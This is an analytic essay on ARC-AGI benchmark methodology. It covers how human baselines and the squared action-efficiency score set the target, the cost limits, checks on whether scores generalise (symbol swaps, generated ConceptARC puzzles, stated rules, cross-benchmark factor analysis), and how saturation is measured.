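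The distinction between a model and its harness matters most when scores are low. A high score shows that the two together can do a task, but testers have to try other harnesses before they can attribute a low score to the model. In July, Sol scored 7.8%, which looked like evidence that leading models could hardly learn an unfamiliar game. Within weeks, developers had the same model scoring several times higher on the public games without changing its weights.

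## How the scoring rule and the human comparison set the target

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares how a system plays with how people play. "Human level" therefore depends on which people ARC Prize tested, what it paid them to do and whose result it chose as the standard. ARC Prize changed that standard within weeks of the launch.

### The people behind the baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They attended 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, and each received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. They got no instructions and only one attempt per game. Staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. Players could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to earlier ones.

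The foundation describes the participants as members of the general public with no special training, but they weren't a representative sample. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and calls the group that tried each game a "small uncontrolled panel". People who sign up for a paid test session in San Francisco may differ from other adults in age, work or familiarity with video games.

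The pay also affected how people played. Some participants rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to try more easy ones, which is a reasonable response to an offer of $5 per game. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the incentive and excluded their sessions, which probably made the remaining players look more persistent than the full group. Participants earned nothing extra for using fewer actions, although the baseline records the number of actions. The launch prompt for AI models didn't mention saving actions either, but developers know the scoring rule and can train for it.

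A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, playing independently, finished every level. The foundation says exactly ten people tested each game, but the candidate games averaged only seven recorded attempts, so some must have had fewer than ten. People played each of the 25 public games between 10 and 54 times.

### Why "humans solve 100%" isn't a typical person's score

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. This is true of every game because ARC Prize revised or dropped any that fell short. If only one person in ten could finish a game, a panel of ten would still include at least two finishers about 26% of the time, so the game could still be included.

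The data ARC Prize released on the public games show how far apart the two ideas are. The table adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

Players get credit for each level they complete, so an unfinished game can still earn points, but a finished game gets less than a full score if the player used more actions than the human baseline. Five of the public games had exactly ten players each, and the table shows how far each player got. If those players had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 67%. Their actual average must be lower because some of them used more actions than the baseline.

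OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is below that ceiling. *momom2's shortform* gives a range of 40% to 80%, read off the foundation's graphs with Claude's help, and much of that range is also below the ceiling. Both estimates are rough, but a typical tester clearly scored well below 100%.

The figures "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" measure different things. The first pools the successes of about ten people, while the second is the efficiency score of a single AI run. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that the test didn't measure humans and machines on one scale. The shortform, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers chose their statistics to get a striking result. That is too harsh, because the foundation states its selection rule openly and a test that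 nobody can finish would be useless.

### The earlier panels

The later human comparison for ARC-AGI-1's private tasks used two people. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that they scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task.

ARC-AGI-2 had a much larger panel. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes testing 1,417 tasks on 400 people, with about nine or ten people trying each. A task qualified if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. Participants spent an average of 2.3 minutes per task, less than half the five minutes that ARC Prize later gave as the average time to solve one. The shorter average may include people who gave up quickly.

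The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is also 100%, for the same reason as in ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that ARC Prize's website gives average human performance as 60%, but doesn't make clear which tasks this covers. On average, about 6.4 out of nine or ten people solved each public training task. An AI system that solves 70% of the tasks would therefore beat the average tester but score 30 points below the 100% human baseline.

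On ARC-AGI-2, the choice of human comparison affects only how people interpret a score. A system that solves 70 of 100 tasks gets 70%, regardless of who took part in the human study. ARC-AGI-3 uses human results to calculate the score, so the same AI run would get a different score if it were compared with a different human panel.

### How the score works

ARC Prize calls the ARC-AGI-3 score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the AI completes, the rule compares the AI's actions, *a*, with the human baseline, *h*:

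level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The scoring rule then takes a weighted average of the level scores, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Early levels teach the controls, and a player can sometimes get through them by luck. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about one time in 355.

The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so a system that finishes only the first four can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the plain average of the game scores.

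Here is a complete calculation for one invented game:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.03, and dividing by 15 gives 26.9%. Without squaring, the total would be 6.1 and the score 40.7%. The AI loses 33.3 points for failing the last level, 26 for being slower than the human baseline, and 13.8 because of the squaring.

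### Where the cap applies

The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of up to 132%. According to the text, the maximum is 115%, which requires squaring the ratio before capping it.

The text is almost certainly right that the cap applies after squaring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio and then limits the level score to 1.15. ARC Prize's software changelog (2026) also describes the cap as a limit on the level score, raised from 100% to 115%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that 62% of the levels its agent completed on the public games earned the maximum of 115%. If the cap came before squaring, the maximum would be higher.

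The order of capping and squaring makes no difference to the score of a system that is slower than people. It matters for a fast system, which can use the extra credit from some levels to make up for a slow one. In the invented game, suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first four levels. If the cap comes after squaring, the AI can take up to 47 actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If the cap came first, it could take up to 67.

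ARC Prize has a good reason to set a cap. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI finds an exploit that takes two, the ratio is ten, and that one level would outweigh the rest of the game. But the cap is low. A system reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using half as many earns nothing more. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average in one of its runs. Readers can tell from the score that such a system has passed the baseline, but not by how much.

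### The argument over squaring

Action efficiency began as a plain ratio. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner of a trial contest, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, using 255,964 actions in total. A small neural network predicted which actions would change the screen, and the program tried those more often. ARC Prize called the entry "smart random" and concluded that some of the trial games were too easy to beat by brute force. It began squaring the ratio in March 2026, shortly before the full launch.

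The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to system actions because a plain ratio makes it hard to tell near-human play from play that is clearly worse. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person would get half credit under a plain ratio, but gets a quarter with squaring. One that needs ten times as many gets 1% instead of 10%. In momom2's view, the rule punishes play below human level "quadratically for no reason".

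That is a fair case for a steeper penalty, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be exactly two. The exponent can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes every level of every game with twice the human number of actions, and another matches the human baseline in 40% of the games and completes no levels in the rest. The plain ratio gives the first system 50% and the second 40%, while squaring gives them 25% and 40%. Someone who cares about breadth would probably prefer the first system, because it worked out how to finish every game.

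The foundation addresses this sort of ambiguity by scoring each level separately. Anyone with the level scores can see where a system slowed down or got stuck, which the headline number doesn't show.

To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because, with squaring, a model that finished at exactly that point would earn only 4% for the level. But a stopped model also can't reach later levels, so the cutoff can have a much larger effect on its score for the whole game. In the invented game, an AI that would have solved level 3 on its 101st action is stopped after 100. It loses less than 4% of the credit for that level, but it also loses any chance at levels 4 and 5, which carry 60% of the weight.

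This matters in practice because ARC Prize later found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. A model that first understands the game late in level 3 might therefore do well from then on.

### Which person sets the baseline

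At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline changed to the upper median among the people who completed the level. For example, if four or five people completed it, the third-fastest sets the baseline.

Suppose four people finished a level in 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and an AI took 20. The AI would score (14 ÷ 20)², or 49%, against the second-best person and (20 ÷ 20)², or 100%, against the upper median.

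ARC Prize made the change because luck had too much influence. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option was better, and that choice determined whether they could still finish in the minimum number of actions. On the same day, ARC Prize raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one had still ended up below 100%. It estimated that the two changes together shifted both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point, which is about as much as the best model scored at launch (0.5%). The effect could have been much larger for a system that finished most levels at somewhat below human speed.

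The shortform objects that the baseline is still noisy, and may be close to perfect play in one game and far from it in another. The foundation replies that the median is less affected by outliers while reflecting "strong but representative" human play. That argument is convincing for the early levels, which most people complete. But in the public game sp80, at least ten of the 12 players completed the first level and only two completed the sixth and last. The slower of those two sets the baseline for that last level, which carries 29% of the game's weight.

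People who give up on a level don't affect its baseline. As a game gets harder, the comparison group shrinks to the most capable or most patient players, so "human level" on a final level can mean the median of a small minority. This is a stricter standard than the word "median" suggests. Alongside each level's baseline, ARC Prize could report the share of players who completed the level. Others can already work this out for the public games from the replays it has released.

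### What action counts leave out

The foundation lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly. It made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to measure them all by the number of actions. A model can reason for an hour between two moves, or try thousands of moves in a simulator it has written, without adding to its action count. People also plan ahead in their heads, but their attempts ended after half an hour.

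RHAE doesn't count training, because it covers the experience in Chollet's formula but not the priors. A system that has practised on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen such a game, if both take the same number of moves.

ARC Prize defends the measure by saying that most benchmarks measure only cost, whereas counting actions measures how much experience of a game a system needed. This is a good reason to count actions, because learning from little experience is a large part of what Chollet meant by intelligence. But it doesn't justify calling a system as efficient as a human without adding "in actions".

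### Why results come with a price

Cost became an important part of ARC results once systems could raise their accuracy by using more computation. If a program has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt and can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts raise its chance to 89%. The program hasn't improved, but ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. When ARC Prize faced this problem with o3's high-compute run in 2024, it listed the retail cost and the cost per task for both of o3's settings. Its leaderboard now plots every score against cost.

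ARC Prize calculates that human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, based on the lowest participation fee and nine games per session. Astra's highest-scoring run cost about $342 per game, or 27 times as much, although it beat the human baseline on actions. On the shorter tasks of ARC-AGI-2, AI systems were already cheap. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at $1.90 per task, while people received $5 per task on top of their fee for turning up.

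These comparisons depend heavily on which costs are counted. ARC Prize notes that most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness, and suggests the brain's energy use as a closer match for a computer's costs. At electricity prices, that energy costs 0.067 cents per game, which would make Astra about half a million times as expensive as a person. But this compares a company's full retail price, including its hardware, staff and profit, with only the cost of the energy a person's brain uses. Retail prices can also fall overnight without any change in the model. Cost figures are useful to a buyer and a reasonable check on brute force, but they are a poor measure of intelligence.

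### The $10,000 limit

Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, as an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.8 had. ARC Prize published the Opus 4.8 score in June 2026 despite the overrun.

The cheapest of Astra's twelve published runs cost 73% more than the $10,000 limit for systems on ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC Prize's post on Astra gives the costs but doesn't mention the limit. The limit remained in the notes on the leaderboard page, next to a description of the new harnesses, and it is still in the November copy of the policy.

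ARC Prize may have decided that an expensive result from a leading model was worth more to the public than a consistent budget, and that choice would be defensible if it said so. But the limit affects comparisons. Outside teams that want ARC Prize to verify an open-source system must still keep running costs under $10,000, while OpenAI's model had up to five times that amount. A team that could raise its score by spending more cannot show it under the same conditions.

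## Checking whether a higher score reflects a more general ability

Even if everyone accepts the harness, the human baseline and the cost behind a new kind of system's high score, the score covers only the tasks in the test. Testers can check whether the underlying ability carries over to anything else by altering the tasks, examining how the system reached its answers, comparing its results with those on other tests, or trying to predict something that happens outside the test. Any of these checks can show that a benchmark measures less than its makers claim, but they can also mislead.

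### Change the surface and keep the rule

Language models receive ARC grids as digits that stand for colours, and the choice of digits is arbitrary. A system that has worked out that coloured cells fall should do equally well with any other set of symbols. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by replacing each digit with a punctuation mark. The row 3 0 1 from the earlier miniature, for example, would become @ ! ?. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, the model scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with punctuation marks. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to 16.8% in one run and 13.5% in the other.

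A drop like this suggests that the score doesn't measure rule-finding alone, because some of the points depended on a familiar code. It also fits the earlier evidence that Gemini 3 recognised ARC's colours from digits alone. But the experiment is preliminary and covers only one model, and the drop could have another cause. Training data contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, so symbols might be harder even for a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 replaces 7, for example, would help separate the two causes because it would change the code but still give the model digits.

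Testers can also keep the rule and change the input. ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people, has ten puzzles for each of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same ideas. They generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs, and tested several open-weight reasoning models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

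On about 70% of the puzzles, the model got some inputs right and others wrong. A test with a single input per puzzle would count many of those as solved. The model got all ten inputs right on 23% of puzzles, which is better than it looks. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on each input, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so it could evidently apply some of the rules reliably. Careless slips also lower the score, since someone who knows every rule but miscopies 3% of the grids would get all ten right only 74% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test people on the new puzzles, so nobody knows what a good human result would be.

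Some of the puzzles may also have been faulty. The researchers checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved all ten inputs, which is good evidence that those puzzles were fair.

Altering a task can mistakenly change its rule as well as its surface. *PotARCin* describes an ARC puzzle on a three-by-three grid in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. One program for generating variants extends the puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This is consistent with the demonstrations, but hardly anyone would infer it from them. When *PotARCin* tested models' solutions on variants from this program, accuracy fell to about 3%. A low score on altered tasks is therefore evidence about the solver only if the demonstrations still determine the altered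 rule.

Passing the check doesn't prove a general ability either. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small image network from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the inputs with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. With 24, it also got all ten inputs right on 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the reasoning models managed with three. The network applies its rules consistently, but it needed eight times as many examples and can only do these puzzles. In Chollet's terms it had much more experience, so testers have to hold the number of examples fixed as well as the rule. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* recommends also changing the complexity and size of the grids, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for one kind of change, such as swapped colours.

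### Ask which rule the system used

Beger and colleagues also asked models to state the rule behind each answer. They gave 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and judged by hand whether each stated rule captured the idea the puzzle's designer intended. Their human data came from unpublished records from the original ConceptARC study.

In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear from a stack. A person described the rule as removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but it treats the colour numbers as quantities when they are only arbitrary codes, and it produced the wrong grid for the test input. The researchers call such a rule "correct-unintended".

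The table gives results for grids presented as text, with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The last three columns divide up the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
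| People | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

o3 matches people on accuracy, but it reached a right answer by an unintended or wrong rule nearly four times as often, which counts against reading its score as humanlike abstraction. Multiplying the first two columns shows that o3 gave a correct grid with the intended rule on 55% of the test grids. For people, the figure is 54% if none of the rules that nobody could classify were the intended one, and 68% if all of them were, so the size of the difference depends on those rules.

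The human accuracy is also lower than in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), which reports 91% for people on ConceptARC and 25% for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues count only first attempts, which probably explains most of the difference in human accuracy.

Accuracy can also understate what a model has understood. When the researchers showed the grids as images, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Gemini's accuracy was 5.8%, and it stated the rule 23.5% of the time. The models often identified the rule but failed to produce the correct grid, sometimes because they misjudged the grid size.

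A system might not have used the rule it stated, although the grid did follow from the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Classifying the rules also takes judgement (pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time). When a model was run three times on the same inputs, its rules fell in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. People worked from pictures, and they might have found some of the same shortcuts if given rows of digits, but nobody has tried this.

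A deeper objection is that a rule can be useful even if it isn't the one the designer intended. For general ability, the rule must carry over to new cases, and altered tasks can show whether it does. For example, Gemini's rule about colour numbers would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

### Using one rule in five ways

Three of the same researchers followed up with *PotARCin* in September 2026. For each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1's training set, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples obeyed it, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 63% and 89% on ordinary ARC answers but passed all five exercises on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

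Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five exercises. A model that passes each exercise 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five 59% of the time. To account for this, *PotARCin* compares five different exercises with one exercise repeated five times, using 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had previously passed everything. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different exercises and 20.2% with a repeated exercise. So testing different uses of a rule does find failures that repetition misses, but it raised the failure rate by only about five percentage points.

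The exercises also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 scored more than nine points below MiniMax M2.5 on ordinary answers, but it passed all five exercises on 38.6% of the puzzles, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax M2.5. A developer choosing between the two by ARC score alone would have picked the model that understood the rules less well.

*PotARCin* also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another exercise wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. This figure is almost bound to be low, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's claim that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. The result does rule out the explanation that the model was faithfully applying a mistaken rule.

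On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five exercises only 1% to 8% of the time. The only human check was that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the ordinary output grid. Without human results on all five exercises, we can't tell how much of the failure is specific to machines. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered their scores.

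Researchers can look for the rule inside an open-weight model's network. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations, then checked how often that state was closer to the state for a puzzle of the same type than to the state for a puzzle of a different type. Chance would give 50%. In the middle of the network, the result was 73.4% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that share one of ConceptARC's ideas. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered the shared-operation figure only to 71.6%, so visual similarity alone doesn't explain it.

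The model seems to sort puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the benchmark's designers used to categorize them. This is still a form of abstraction, but the researchers haven't shown that the model relies on it to solve puzzles. They suggest testing this by altering the model's internal state directly and seeing whether its answers change.

### The game models that GPT-6 Astra wrote

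ARC-AGI-3 gives testers more to inspect, because a model with the Standard harness has to write down any information it will use later. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for these notes. In the game s5i5, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Another records which point on the screen operates each control, such as "rotate=(49,18)". ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but thought Astra's were unusually precise.

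These notes are better evidence than the rules in the ConceptARC study because Astra had to play from them, and a wrong note would soon make it waste moves. A model can write a tidy rule alongside an answer that it found some other way. Astra also used too few actions to have been playing by trial and error. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

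Notes could also be evidence against the test. If a model wrote out a game's full rules before pressing a key, that would suggest it had recognised a familiar type of game, as Claude Opus 5 may have done on one Witness game. ARC Prize picked its examples to illustrate a point, and it doesn't say how often Astra's notes were accurate or how early the right rules appeared. The readable notes also come from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored much lower.

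ARC Prize points out that its games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Short symbolic descriptions work best in such settings, so even accurate notes on the games may not show that a system could learn a new job, where colleagues change their minds and tasks have no clear finish.

### Compare the results with other tests

If ARC-AGI measures the ability to learn, its ranking of models should match the rankings from other tests of learning more closely than those from tests of factual knowledge. An equally close match with both would be evidence that it doesn't measure this ability.

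Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but height is not a measure of vocabulary. Three studies from 2026 show how serious this problem is for researchers who compare AI benchmarks.

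Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles and language tasks. The paper used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, which suggests that the apparent general ability partly reflected model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

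Kearns then built a model in which size feeds into several abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This model split the dominant factor into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the shape of the curve, although Kearns attributes it to including size. In the abstract, Kearns also claims better predictions on tests left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

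Companies rarely publish the number of parameters in leading commercial models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It analysed 96 model configurations from July 2026 with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work such as handling bank customers' requests. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date cut the factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to twice as large.

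Zhu tested in two ways whether the work benchmarks measure something distinct. In a structural test, Zhu found no separate factor behind them. In a predictive test, Zhu estimated each work score from the other eleven benchmarks, using either a single average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the differences between models and the factors explained 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would produce. The predictive test therefore suggested more than one ability, although the structural test had suggested only one.

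Two results narrow the disagreement. Three factors also improved the predictions for the eight academic benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that paid work draws on a special ability. The gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. A validity claim can therefore depend on the statistical test, so a benchmark's makers should say which one they ran.

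In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the widest range of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48 for the analysis. They checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as to those on other reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels didn't correspond to different abilities.

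In a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The bias test BBQ shows how a benchmark's label can mislead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

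If models' ARC scores agreed with their scores on another grid puzzle marked by exact match, that would be weak evidence of a more general ability, because the shared format alone could produce the agreement. Agreement with a test of learning in a different format would be stronger evidence, especially among models released at about the same time. Desai and colleagues included only single-turn benchmarks, so they can't show whether scores on an interactive test like ARC-AGI-3 would follow a different pattern.

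### Predict something outside the test

All three studies compare tests with other tests. If every benchmark shares a weakness, such as using only clear questions with checkable answers, their results can agree perfectly and still be poor evidence of how a system performs elsewhere. The remaining check is to choose an outcome outside the tests in advance and see whether the score predicts it.

A suitable outcome for ARC-AGI-3 to predict might be how quickly a model learns to use a company's in-house software that has never appeared online. Testers would record the ARC-AGI-3 scores first, then count each model's mistakes over its first 50 jobs. Newer models would do better anyway, so it isn't enough for high scorers to do better. Release date and size alone explained 46% of the differences on Zhu's work benchmarks, and an average of other tests explained 77%. If ARC-AGI-3 scores didn't improve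 predictions like these, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the test measures something other benchmarks miss.

This check tends to fail for new kinds of systems, where it would be most useful. A relationship that held for older models may not hold for one that works differently. Kearns fitted predictions to the lowest-scoring 80% of models on each task and applied them to the top 20%. For predictions that used only model size, the average squared error rose from 1.70 to 3.56. The outcome also needs to be measured soundly, because a model can fail at a job because of bad software or a careless grader.

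### The mathematician that couldn't play the games

In July 2026, two results for GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI reported that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but the model scored only 7.8% on puzzle games that members of the public can play. The conjecture says that in any network where no single line is the only link between two parts, you can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. On the wire frame of a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. Professional mathematicians had failed to settle the general case.

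One explanation for Sol's lower score is a poor interface. On the public games, OpenAI's two memory settings closed about 70% of the gap between Sol's score and its estimate for the average human tester. OpenAI also points to commercial games that Sol has beaten using other software, including a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after Sol's training data ended. This is weaker evidence, because such games come with written explanations and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a well-known game.

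The grid format may also have caused trouble. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that its agent wasted actions mainly by misreading the screen, and seldom by planning badly. Given an early text description of the games, the agent scored only 3 out of 28 points for understanding what it saw, and mistook working gauges for decoration. But the grid format can't be the main barrier for every model, since Astra scored far higher than Sol with the same Standard harness.

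Astra's result also shows that the interface can't fully explain Sol's result. Sol must have lacked something Astra had, whether that was skill at taking notes, practice with similar games or a greater ability to learn from experience.

Mathematics and the games may still call for separate abilities. A conjecture is fully stated at the start, the training data contains decades of related work, and the solver can reason at length without acting. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to press keys to discover what the problem is. A model, like a person, could be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at the games. If so, the gap should persist when the interface improves. It shrank a great deal but didn't vanish, so a separate weakness may explain part of the original score.

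The test may be a poor measure of general intelligence, but Sol's success in original mathematics doesn't prove that, even though Sol scored only 7.8%. The two results are different kinds of evidence. Solving a conjecture shows what Sol can do at its best, but it is a single success, and OpenAI's post doesn't say how many other problems Sol tried and failed to solve. The benchmark score is an average over games that somebody else chose, so it shows how reliably Sol copes with one unfamiliar setting.

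The criticism does hold against a stronger reading of the score. ARC Prize treats a low score as a sign of a gap between current AI and general intelligence, but doesn't treat a high one as proof of AGI. Its argument therefore depends mostly on low scores, which are the ones a bad interface distorts most. The interface is the best-supported explanation for most of Sol's result, and a real weakness at learning through action is the most likely cause of the rest. Although the 7.8% fairly measured how Sol performed with that harness, it was a poor measure of what Sol could learn.

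Two experiments would test this account. Researchers could give Sol a hard mathematical problem through the Standard harness, wiping its reasoning after every step, and see whether its performance collapses there too. They could also have people play an ARC-AGI-3 game as a relay, with a new person making each move from the previous player's notes. If the relay teams also did badly, a low score with that harness would be weak evidence about whether the player can learn.

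## When to correct, refresh, replace or retire a benchmark

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. The test had gone from being too hard to separate the leading models to being almost too easy. Maintainers can correct, refresh, replace or retire such a test, but each option gives up some of the comparisons that the old scores allowed.

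### How to tell that a benchmark is saturated

Suppose two models solve 96% and 93% of 120 tasks, the number in each of ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets. If we treat the tasks as independent draws, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*), which is 1.8 percentage points for the first model and 2.3 for the second. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 2.3²), or about 2.9 points. Researchers usually want a gap of about twice the standard error, nearly six points here, before they rule out luck. Two equally able models would differ by three points or more about 30% of the time.

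Comparing the models task by task helps a little, because both faced the same tasks. The scores correspond to about 115 and 112 correct answers. In the clearest possible case, the better model solved every task the other did, plus three more. But if the models were equally good and disagreed on three tasks, all three would favour the same model one time in four. The test would need about 440 tasks for a three-point gap to count as more than luck by the first method.

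Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this kind of reasoning into a measure of saturation and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when nobody can separate the top models statistically and the scores are also close to the highest anyone can reach. If the scores are alike but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may spread the scores out again. Their index uses the top five models:

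R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when all five models tie, 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error, and 0.02 when it equals two. Akhtar and colleagues call a score of 0.7 or above high saturation and 0.9 or above very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of tasks in the standard error with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. This treats a test with 120 tasks as if it had about 11. If the scores of the top five models on such a test ranged from 93% to 96%, the index would be 0.91, or "very high". With the full 120 tasks in the formula, it would be 0.35, or "moderate". When the researchers used the full number of tasks for all 60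 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five bands. The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count. Using the full number of tasks can only lower the index, so at most 29 benchmarks would count as saturated under that rule.

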